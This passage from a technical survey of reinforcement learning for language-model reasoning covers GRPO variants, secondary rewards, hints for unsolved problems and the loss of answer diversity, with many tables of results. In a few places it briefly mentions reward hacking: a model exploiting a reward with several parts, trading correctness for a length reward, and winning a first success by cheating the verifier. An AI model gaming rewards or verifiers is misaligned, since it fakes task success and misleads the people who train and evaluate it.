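In an all-correct group, this leaves only $\nu_c$, the variation in reasoning quality. In an all-wrong group it is zero, so the judge cannot train the model to write elegant wrong answers.

The second stage shortened answers from an average of 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.4%. Other secondary rewards did worse from the same starting point:

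| Reward in the second stage | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for each step (*SCOPE-RL*) | 66.4% | 5,815 |
| One overall score from the judge | 64.0% | 7,277 |
| Labels for each step, without the length factor | 63.3% | 7,882 |
| A penalty for overlong answers | 59.8% | 6,424 |

The length penalty lowered accuracy by six points. The step labels appear to have taught the model something that people value. When both models had answered correctly, a panel of three experts preferred the *SCOPE-RL* model's reasoning to the GRPO model's in 141 of 200 cases. The second stage may, however, have narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. On one 15-problem AIME 2025 exam, the number of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 14 (93.3%) after the first stage to 12 (80.0%) after the second.

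The reliability of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is less certain. The researchers did not test it against experts, but they did test Gemini-3-flash-preview, the judge they used for evaluation. Its division of steps into useful and other matched the experts' consensus 88% of the time, close to the 90% agreement between the experts. If eight correct solutions deserved equal scores and the training judge wrongly marked down one step in one of them, that solution would get an advantage of −2.65.

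### Normalising each reward separately

When correctness is tied, ordinary GRPO cancels the weight of a secondary reward because it adds the rewards before dividing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward $k$ within the group and only then applies its weight $w_k$:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

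A reward that is constant in the group contributes zero. The trainer finally normalises the sums across the whole batch. Before that last step, a brevity reward of 1 for one correct answer and 0 for the rest has these effects:

| Group and answer | GRPO, weight 0.01 | GDPO, weight 0.01 | GDPO, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct: the short answer | +2.65 | +0.03 | +2.65 |
| Four correct, four wrong: the short correct answer | +1.01 | +1.03 | +3.65 |
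| The same group: another correct answer | +0.99 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
| The same group: a wrong answer | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

A small weight on brevity now keeps its effect small in an all-correct group. With a weight of 1, brevity has a full-sized effect in every group where lengths differ, including groups with both correct and incorrect answers. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same normalisation, relies on the constant in the denominator to stabilise rewards that barely vary. That constant has little effect on a pass-or-fail check. If seven of eight answers pass a format check, the standard deviation is 0.331 and the failing answer still gets −2.65 from that reward.

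The final batch normalisation can also undo part of the protection. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, this normalisation multiplies the remaining advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $M$ is the number with any variance. If a quarter of the groups have variance, their advantages double. If correctness were tied in every group, the short answer's advantage would return from +0.03 to about +2.65.

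*GDPO* also presents normalising each reward separately as a way to recover groups with equal totals, but its example does not work. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 for one reward and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. The normalised values are opposites, so they cancel when the rewards are weighted equally. Separate normalisation can never break a tie in the total with two equally weighted binary rewards, although it can with three or more.

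The measured gains are modest. In tool calling, averaged over five runs, *GDPO* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. Without the division, the format reward was probably too weak to learn from, because it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Removing the division prevents a minor reward from dominating training, but the model can also fail to learn from a reward it needs.

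The effect of a length reward is clearer in the mathematics experiments. The model received one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a wrong answer within the limit scored the same as a correct one over it. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

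A better remedy was to pay the length reward only for correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B then scored as follows on AIME 2024, where the test allowed up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
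| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO's 4.4-point advantage in the last two rows is little more than one problem out of 30. Making the length reward conditional on correctness helped both methods. An all-wrong group now stays tied, so the model cannot learn from it to shorten its wrong answers, though it still learns only brevity from an all-correct group. The condition also reinforces correctness, because positively correlated rewards strengthen each other when summed, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows. Verma reports that GDPO failed on a search agent, and recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness if a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

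### Should filtering test correctness or the total reward?

Secondary rewards also complicate filtering and dynamic sampling, because a group can be tied in correctness but not in total reward. verl's *Recipe* (2025) for DAPO lets the trainer choose which score to test, and its example uses accuracy. The two tests keep different groups:

| Group of eight | Test on correctness | Test on total reward |
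|---|---|---|
| All correct, one answer slightly too long | drop | keep |
| All wrong, but some programs pass more tests than others | drop | keep |
| Four long correct answers and four short wrong ones, with one point each for correctness and brevity | keep | drop |

In the first row, GRPO can greatly amplify a small penalty. The recipe's length penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, so an answer that runs 41 tokens into that range loses about 0.01. If all eight answers are correct and the other seven incur no penalty, GRPO gives the long one an advantage of −2.65. A test on correctness prevents this by dropping the group. In the third row, the same test keeps a group in which every total is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the group takes up a place in the batch without contributing.

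Whether to filter groups by correctness depends on what the secondary reward is for. If it mildly restrains length or style, filtering keeps it from dominating training once the problems become easy, while leaving it a small influence in mixed groups. If it measures progress, filtering removes the groups where it is most useful: the all-wrong groups that TRCA learns from and the all-correct groups in which *SCOPE-RL* refines the model's reasoning.

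When a reward is finely graded, testing the total reward for zero variance filters out almost no groups, because a judge's scores or a penalty based on exact length almost never tie. Requiring a minimum variance would restore some filtering, but with the difficulty for partial credit described above. The logs also need separate figures for correctness, because otherwise the reported share of zero-variance groups can fall to almost nothing while the model still gets every answer wrong in most groups.

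## How can a model learn from problems it never solves?

A model can learn from a problem it has never solved after it gets a first correct answer. If its success rate is low but not close to zero, sampling more answers will produce one. If the rate is close to zero, the trainer has to help with a hint, part of a known solution, or practice on easier versions of the task. In several experiments, models trained with such help later solved many of these problems without it. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes rare solutions common.

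Verma describes a training run without help on a task far beyond the base model's ability. The reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because every answer in every group was wrong.

### How far does more sampling go?

Setting pass@$n$ for a single problem, $1-(1-p)^n$, to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Success rate $p$ | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one success | Groups of eight |
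|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 375 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

At a success rate of 1%, a few dozen visits to the problem will usually produce a success. At 0.1%, the amount of sampling needed becomes hard to justify. For 1,000 such problems, the trainer would need about 3 million rollouts, slightly more than Le and colleagues used in their longest run of dynamic sampling. At zero, more sampling only adds failures. A language model gives every token some probability, so its success rate is seldom exactly zero, but a rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero.

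"Never solved" always means never solved within some number of attempts, and the formula also shows that the true success rate may still be above zero. After 64 failures in a row, rates of up to 4.6% remain plausible, and after 128, rates of up to 2.3%.

Making the model's choices more random does not seem to help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on very hard mathematics problems with an entropy bonus, with looser clipping, and with an objective that directly rewards pass@k. None made noticeably more problems solvable, and the first two made entropy grow out of control. The pass@k objective has the same difficulty as the ordinary one, because all $k$ attempts fail when the model never solves the problem.

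### What help does to a group

Suppose a hint raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 30%. The chance that a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones then rises from 0.8% to 94%. But if the hint gives away the solution, all eight answers are correct and the group has zero variance again.

Even a mixed group does not directly train the skill the model needs. If $h$ is the hint, the trainer reinforces answers according to $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$, but at test time the model sees only $x$. Improvement carries over only because both prompts use the same parameters. Each method therefore needs some way to wean the model off the help:

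| Help | What changes in the group | How the model is weaned |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | A success with a hint replaces one of the failures | Hints start late, and only all-wrong groups get them |
| Opening of a known solution | The problem with the opening forms a second, often mixed group | Half of the prompts have no opening |
| Worked trace from a stronger model | All rollouts see the first few steps | The number of steps shrinks as the model succeeds |
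| Easier variants | The easier problems give mixed groups first | None needed, since the hard prompt never changes |
| Feedback and a retry | Later attempts use advice based on earlier failures | A teacher revises and withdraws the advice |

### Hints for all-wrong groups

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no hints during the first 15% of training. Many problems that look impossible at first become solvable in this period, for example because the model learns the answer format. After that, when every answer in a group is wrong, the trainer tries a hint about the relevant concept, then one about the overall plan, then a concrete step of the calculation. It stops at the first hint that produces a correct answer and replaces one of the wrong answers with it.

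The group now has both correct and wrong answers, but the trainer computes the correct answer's probability with the hint still in the prompt. So the update's only direct effect on the original prompt is to make the remaining wrong answers less likely, as with the negative advantages described earlier.

Some of the skill still transferred. Across five models, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.7 points higher than with plain GRPO. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 45.2% to 50.9%. These scores come from the best checkpoint. Each problem was answered only once, so the 13-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to four problems.

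Giving hints from the first step, with no help-free period, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 9.2%. This erased most of the gain and suggests that the model came to depend on hints. *Scaf-GRPO* also reports how often a problem went from needing a hint to being solved without one in the first 300 steps. This happened 2,670 times for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while plain GRPO had 1,123 cases of a problem going from failure to success. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

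### Starting from part of a known solution

Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a human-written solution and tell it to continue from there. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. For each problem, they tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one that led to a success. The opening stays the same throughout training. To wean the model off the openings, they include each problem once with its opening and once without.

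They then tested the models on the same hard problems without any openings, and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition that was not part of the training set:

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with and without openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard, plus 256 easy ones | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
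| The same, with openings added | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard, plus about 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, with openings added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The first row shows a starting success rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, 128 failures in a row happen almost half the time. The nonzero starting rate explains how ordinary training on the hard problems alone could reach 13.6%. The openings added only two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. The gain on HMMT suggests that the model did not just memorise answers to its training problems.

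Fine-tuning the model on the full human-written solutions worked much worse. It left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered the model's HMMT score to 24.5%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's own style of reasoning.

The skill may transfer because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model that starts from a given opening may also rework the opening itself. In a test of this explanation, the model was told not to repeat or rephrase the opening. It then did better on problems with openings and worse on problems without them, which supports the idea that revisiting the early steps teaches the model to reach them on its own.

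### Traces from a stronger model

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, began with 2,000 competition problems, of which Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 in all of 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on the full set left most of these unsolved. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed more than 75% of them in eight attempts. Showing the untrained model part of a worked solution from DeepSeek-V3.2 had a much larger effect:

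| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 on the 147 problems | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

One training method limits how many solution steps the model sees for each problem. On each visit to a problem, the trainer shows a random number of steps, from zero up to the limit. If at least half of the rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new limit, and failures never raise it. With a nine-step solution, the model at first works unaided on one visit in ten. After it succeeds with four steps shown, it works unaided on one visit in five, and once the limit reaches zero, on every visit. An earlier method, AdaBack, gives more help after failures. In a test by the newer method's developers, AdaBack's share of unaided visits stopped rising at about 40%.

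Zhu and Han trained on 128 of the never-solved problems and compared the results with plain GRPO on all 2,000 problems. The average over nine benchmarks was 47.3% with their method, 45.8% with AdaBack and 44.3% with plain GRPO. On 22 never-solved problems that they had kept out of training, the scores were 31.8%, 29.5% and 23.9%, in the same order. Their method uses about one sixteenth as many problems as plain GRPO, but it doesn't save computation, since all runs took 1,200 steps and the initial test alone took 128,000 rollouts.

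*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) instead puts the help into the model's weights. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the known solutions to the problems in all-wrong groups. The model with the adapter tries those problems again, and its correct answers replace failures. The trainer then updates the model without the adapter and discards the adapter. This turned about 43% of all-wrong groups into mixed ones.

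Because the prompt contains no hint, the successes directly reinforce answers to the original prompt. The method has to correct for the adapter making these answers more likely, and the correction weakens learning from the most novel steps. If the plain model gives a token a probability of 1% and the adapter raises it to 50%, that token gets one fiftieth of the usual update. Over five seeds, the method beat the same training without the adapter by 3.8 points, averaged over four benchmarks and four values of $k$. Ding compared the best checkpoints at equal numbers of steps, although each step with the adapter takes more computation.

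### Easier versions of the task

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task on which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

Four training methods, including Dr. GRPO and VinePPO, ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the model's chance of success, so the scores are zero if every continuation fails. A third method had a stronger model judge progress. About half of its step scores were non-zero, but the trained model's answers degenerated into repetition. The fourth method rewards at least one success in several attempts, and it also produced repetitive answers.

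Changing the data worked where these methods failed. When half of the training graphs had only five branches of five nodes, Dr. GRPO reached about 85% on the large graphs. A model trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65% on the large ones, so most of the skill came from the easier task. Graphs simpler than these did not help. With two branches, the model learned to check only two, and with two nodes per branch, it learned to look up a single connection. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so the trainer did not need to know the right size in advance.

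This result seems to conflict with the table from Qu and colleagues, in which easy problems lowered the success rate on hard ones. The results probably differ because one procedure solves every star graph, while a competition problem may have little in common with an easier one. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one easy problem and one hard one, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, and an unrelated one slowed it down a lot. Dilution may also account for part of the drop in the table, because only about a fifth of the training prompts were hard when the set included 1,000 easy problems.

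### Feedback and another attempt

A model can also try again after reading an explanation of what went wrong. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this process throughout training. At regular intervals, a teacher model reads the student's attempts, diagnoses its mistakes and writes advice, which the trainer adds to later prompts. Some of the advice applies to a whole class of tasks and some to a single hard problem. The teacher checks the class-wide advice on separate tasks before using it, and reduces or removes the help as the student improves.

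When the student was tested without advice, training with a teacher raised its success rate on household tasks by 7.2 points over the same training without one. In mathematics, the gain was at most 2.0 points. The advice has to fit the student. Without the check on separate tasks, household success fell by 14.1 points, and the student scored 8.1 points lower with a fixed set of published advice than with none.

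### Making more of a rare success

Finding one correct answer does not ensure that the model learns it. If the success rate is still very low, most later groups will also contain only wrong answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that updates on other problems can narrow the policy before training has reinforced the rare solution often enough.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DA3PO, a method that gives rare successes more weight. It uses DAPO's dynamic sampling and doubles the advantage of every correct answer in a group where fewer than half are correct. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer's advantage rises from 3.87 to 7.75. All-wrong groups still contribute nothing, so the model can learn from a problem only when at least one answer in the group is correct.

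They trained two models on DAPO-Math-17k and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. The pass@k column uses 8 or 32 attempts, depending on the benchmark:

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| | DA3PO | 39.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 41.5% | 62.9% |
| | DA3PO | 46.9% | 68.8% |

The gains are large and similar for both models, but the scores come from the best checkpoints, and the researchers chose the factor of two using the same benchmarks. With a factor of 2.5, the smaller model's accuracy dropped to 36.3%.

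The theory behind the method is less convincing. Gan and colleagues prove that dynamic sampling increases the average penalty on wrong answers to hard prompts, which is the bias of mixed groups described earlier. But it also discards the wrong answers in all-wrong groups. The two effects cancel, so the total penalty per sampled prompt is unchanged.

A simpler explanation is that doubling gives more weight to hard problems. Since correct and wrong answers have average scores of $\nabla p/p$ and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, doubling the first term multiplies a group's expected update by

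$$\frac{2/p + 1/(1-p)}{1/p + 1/(1-p)} = 2 - p$$

The factor that scales up the successes is 1.9 at a success rate of 10% and 1.6 at 40%. A comparison with a method that scales up the whole group by the same factor would show whether scaling up only the successes matters.

### Does training create new ability?

Researchers usually study this by comparing a model's pass@k before and after training at a large $k$. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@1024 unchanged, it has probably made existing solutions more common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the best-known finding, from Yue and colleagues (2025). Standard RLVR often improved pass@1, but at large $k$ the trained models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. One would expect this from a method that can only reinforce answers the model already produces.

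*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model solved occasionally. There is little to lose on problems it never solved. On this view, training must stop destroying rare solutions before anyone can judge whether it creates new ones.

Other experiments found gains at large $k$. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that early in training pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but over time the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Zhu and Han report that training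 with help from a stronger model's solutions gave higher pass@k on AIME at every $k$ up to 256.

Chance complicates the evidence on both sides. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256. Some problems will therefore seem to become solvable, and others to become unsolvable, even without training. Overall pass@256 avoids this bias because it does not select problems by their earlier results.

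Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. A base model whose answers vary widely can therefore score well at large $k$ by chance, and training that makes its answers more consistent can lower the score without removing any real ability.

The star graphs are the clearest case of new ability, since the model went from no reward to about 85%. However, the task is artificial, and the model built up the skill from smaller graphs that it could sometimes solve. For mathematics, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR adds a few newly solvable problems early on and then mostly makes known solutions more reliable. Outside help seems to add more. For a user, going from one success in a million attempts to one in two is a new ability, although a critic can always describe it as a rare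 solution made common, because a model gives some probability to every answer.

### When the problem is not actually hard

A group can also be all-wrong because of a fault in the problem, the answer key or the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, traces them to wrong or incomplete reference answers, to the extraction of the final answer, and to the checking program or judge. Each cause calls for a different check:

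| Cause | Typical signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard problem | Complete answers that disagree with each other | Sample more, or show part of a solution |
| Truncated answers | Many rollouts end at the token limit | Sample again with a higher limit |
| Wrong answer key | Many rollouts agree on an answer that differs from the key | Have a stronger model or a person solve the problem |
| Faulty verifier | Right answers in an unexpected form | Submit the reference answer and see whether it passes |
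| Unsolvable prompt | A missing figure or condition | Read the prompt, and try a stronger model |

None of these signs is conclusive. Rollouts can agree on a wrong answer because the model has a consistent misconception, for example.

The most common mistake may be sampling too few rollouts per prompt. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined 218 prompts that an earlier study had excluded because they earned no reward in training. In a later test with 128 rollouts per prompt, 116 of them yielded at least one correct answer. Chakma and colleagues also compared the lists of hard prompts from two independent tests. With 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, the overlap (the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per prompt.

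Truncation mattered less in their data. Raising the limit on answer length from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated answers from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the list of hard prompts changed no more than it did when they repeated the test with the same limit. Qu and colleagues found that problems are usually easy to train on if they look hard only because of truncation, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

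On problems with images, the model may fail because it misreads the image. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Stable-MM-R1* by giving the model a correct description of the image. If the model then solves the problem, they add a hint about what the image shows to the training prompt. Otherwise, they add a hint about the reasoning. With these hints, about 30% of the problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts became problems it sometimes solved.

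Wrong answer keys become more dangerous when the trainer gives hints. Under plain GRPO, a wrong key usually produces an all-wrong group, so the reward contributes no gradient. If a hint leads some attempts to the wrong answer in the key, the group becomes mixed and training rewards the error. A first success can also come from cheating the verifier. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) proposes a method for correcting wrong keys during training and notes that researchers have hardly studied them in RLVR.

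Before training, Zhu and Han dropped the 11 of their 147 never-solved problems on which the stronger model's answer did not match the key. Some of these may just have been too hard for that model as well, but a problem without a confirmed solution is a poor source of hints.

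## What happens to the diversity of answers?

Training with GRPO usually makes a model's answers less varied, including its correct ones. In plain GRPO, this happens in mixed groups, where training reinforces the correct answers that were sampled but not the rare ones that sampling missed. All-correct groups do not reduce variety further, but they also do not help the model recover a method it has lost. The Olmo 3 open models lost most of their diversity before reinforcement learning began.

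### How a correct method disappears

Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common method 48% of the time and by a rare method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. About 85% of groups of eight contain no answer that uses the rare method. A typical group has four answers that use the common method and four wrong answers. Training on it makes the common method more likely and the wrong answers less likely, but does not directly reinforce the rare method. The rare method's share of the correct answers therefore falls. Its probability can fall too, because probabilities must sum to 1.

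Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that this imbalance compounds. They treat each method as a separate option with its own adjustable score. If two correct methods have probabilities $\pi_1 > \pi_2$ and every correct answer has advantage $A^+$, one group changes the logarithm of their ratio by an average of

$$\eta\,A^+\,G\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is always positive, and it grows as the gap widens. Once the rare method's probability falls to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight include it, so it has little chance to recover. In a small simulation with three correct options, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that started ahead. When all options started equal, chance picked the winner. The proof leaves out one complication of language models, which is that methods share parameters, so training on one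 can also help another.

The reward does not prevent a policy from losing correct methods. A policy that always uses one correct method gets the same reward as a policy that uses ten equally often. Both produce only all-correct groups, so every advantage is zero. The reward then stops narrowing the policy on that prompt, but it also cannot restore a lost method. Only a KL penalty or training on other prompts could do that.

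A positive advantage for all-correct groups would continue the narrowing. Under the same simplified model, if every answer in such a group gets +1 and the success rate is $p$, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of

$$\eta\,G\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\Big(\frac{1}{p} - 1\Big)$$

The last factor is 0.11 at a success rate of 90% and zero at 100%. Even at 100%, chance imbalances in the samples can accumulate.

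### Which group sizes miss rare answers most often?

A group does the most damage to a rare method when it is mixed, so that it changes the policy, but does not include that method. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability of this. If $\tau$ is the probability of the rare method, it is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. The other two subtract the cases where the group also has zero variance because its rollouts are all correct or all wrong. The result is highest at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often have zero variance and leave the policy unchanged, and very large groups usually include the rare method.

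The table gives this probability for the example above, next to results from training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at different group sizes. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Group size | Mixed but missing the rare method (example) | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
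| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight, a common choice in practice. The close match with the example is partly luck, because other success rates would move the peak, and the theory does not predict where the peak falls for a real model. A second measurement fits the same account. Plyusov and colleagues collected correct answers that the base model rarely gave and measured how much less likely training made them. Their negative log-likelihood rose by 0.19 with groups of two, 0.68 with groups of eight and 0.52 with groups of 32.

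### Giving easy groups less weight

F-GRPO, the method that Plyusov and colleagues propose, reduces the influence of groups with many correct answers. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$(1-\hat p)^{\gamma}$$

where $\hat p$ is the fraction correct and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. The multiplier on the contrast between correct and wrong answers changes from $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ to $\sqrt{\hat p}\,(1-\hat p)$, which is highest when a third of the answers are correct. With one correct answer out of eight, it barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.31. With seven out of eight, it drops from 0.33 to 0.12. Zero-variance groups still contribute nothing, so any benefit comes from the mixed groups.

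The researchers tested the rule with groups of eight on GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, a variant that caps the probability ratio without discarding any token's gradient:

| Model | Method | pass@1, without and with the weight | pass@256, without and with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 37.3%, 38.6% | 64.1%, 70.3% |
| | DAPO | 39.4%, 40.5% | 69.3%, 72.5% |
| | CISPO | 39.5%, 39.5% | 73.2%, 76.8% |
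| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 39.9%, 42.7% | 71.1%, 76.0% |
| | DAPO | 45.1%, 45.3% | 76.1%, 76.4% |
| | CISPO | 45.8%, 46.0% | 75.3%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 23.0%, 23.0% | 59.9%, 63.4% |
| | DAPO | 24.3%, 24.8% | 54.2%, 62.3% |
| | CISPO | 24.1%, 24.5% | 58.0%, 59.7% |

Pass@256 rose in all nine comparisons, and pass@1 never fell. Some of the benefit comes from making smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate of plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B to match the average reduction in update size, pass@256 rose by 5.1 points to 69.2%, compared with a gain of 6.2 points for F-GRPO. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate gained only 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for F-GRPO. Another method, differential smoothing, reached a higher pass@256 on mathematics than F-GRPO (73.8%) but a slightly lower pass@1 (37.7%).

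A higher pass@256 does not necessarily mean more varied solutions. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes where only one sequence of moves counted as correct. F-GRPO again did better, with a pass@256 of 76% to 97% depending on group size, compared with 67% to 77% for GRPO. With only one correct answer per maze, the difference must come from how many mazes the model could solve.

### What pass@k cannot detect

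Pass@k depends only on the success rate. If two models solve a problem equally often, they have the same pass@k at every $k$, even if one always gives the same solution and the other gives a hundred different ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters in practice.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems with either GRPO or rejection fine-tuning. In rejection fine-tuning, the trainer samples eight answers, keeps the shortest correct one and trains the model to imitate it. One version added a KL penalty. They measured the variety of correct answers with distinct-3, the number of different three-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of such sequences. Ten identical answers would score at most 0.1.

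| Measure | GRPO | Rejection fine-tuning | The same with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Distinct-3, correct answers | 0.436 | 0.512 | 0.509 |
| Distinct-3, correct answers cut to the same length | 0.456 | 0.531 | 0.528 |
| Change in token entropy during training | −0.055 | +0.028 | +0.032 |

The two methods had indistinguishable pass@32 scores, but the correct answers after GRPO had about 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences (distinct-3). The distinct-3 results come from two seeds and the others from three. GRPO's higher accuracy may explain part of the gap, because it gives GRPO more correct answers per problem, and three-word sequences repeat more often in a larger pool of text. Cutting the answers to the same length does not correct for their number. The comparison also does not show which feature of GRPO caused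 the difference, since the two methods differ in their loss, baseline and use of wrong answers.

Distinct-3 measures wording, so it counts two phrasings of one method as different. To measure methods directly, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench. Its tasks have many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and its verifier identifies which solution the model found. If a fraction $q_c$ of the correct answers uses solution $c$, the chance that two correct answers differ is

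$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

The diversity measure is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it splits its answers evenly between two. Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO or a third method lowered this measure in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Leading models also repeat themselves. On 128 graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings in eight attempts at each problem. This result does not show which stage of training caused the repetition.

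Each measure therefore answers a different question:

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | Whether any of $k$ answers is correct | Variety among correct answers |
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | Whether different words lead to different methods |
| Number of different final answers | Variety of results | It falls automatically when the model makes fewer mistakes |
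| Distinct-3 on correct answers | Variety of wording | Whether the method changes |
| ModeBench's measure | Variety of correct solutions | Tasks where a program cannot identify the solution |

### Rewarding variety

A diversity bonus can restore the training signal in all-correct groups. *DSDR* (2026) adds such a bonus to correct answers only, and proves that an all-correct group gets non-zero advantages whenever its answers have different diversity scores. The trainer has to score each answer separately. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if every reward gets the same bonus for the whole group's diversity, subtracting the mean removes it.

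Standard-deviation normalisation gives even a tiny diversity bonus a full-sized effect in an all-correct group, as it does with the brevity bonus described earlier. The diversity score therefore needs to reflect real differences in method.

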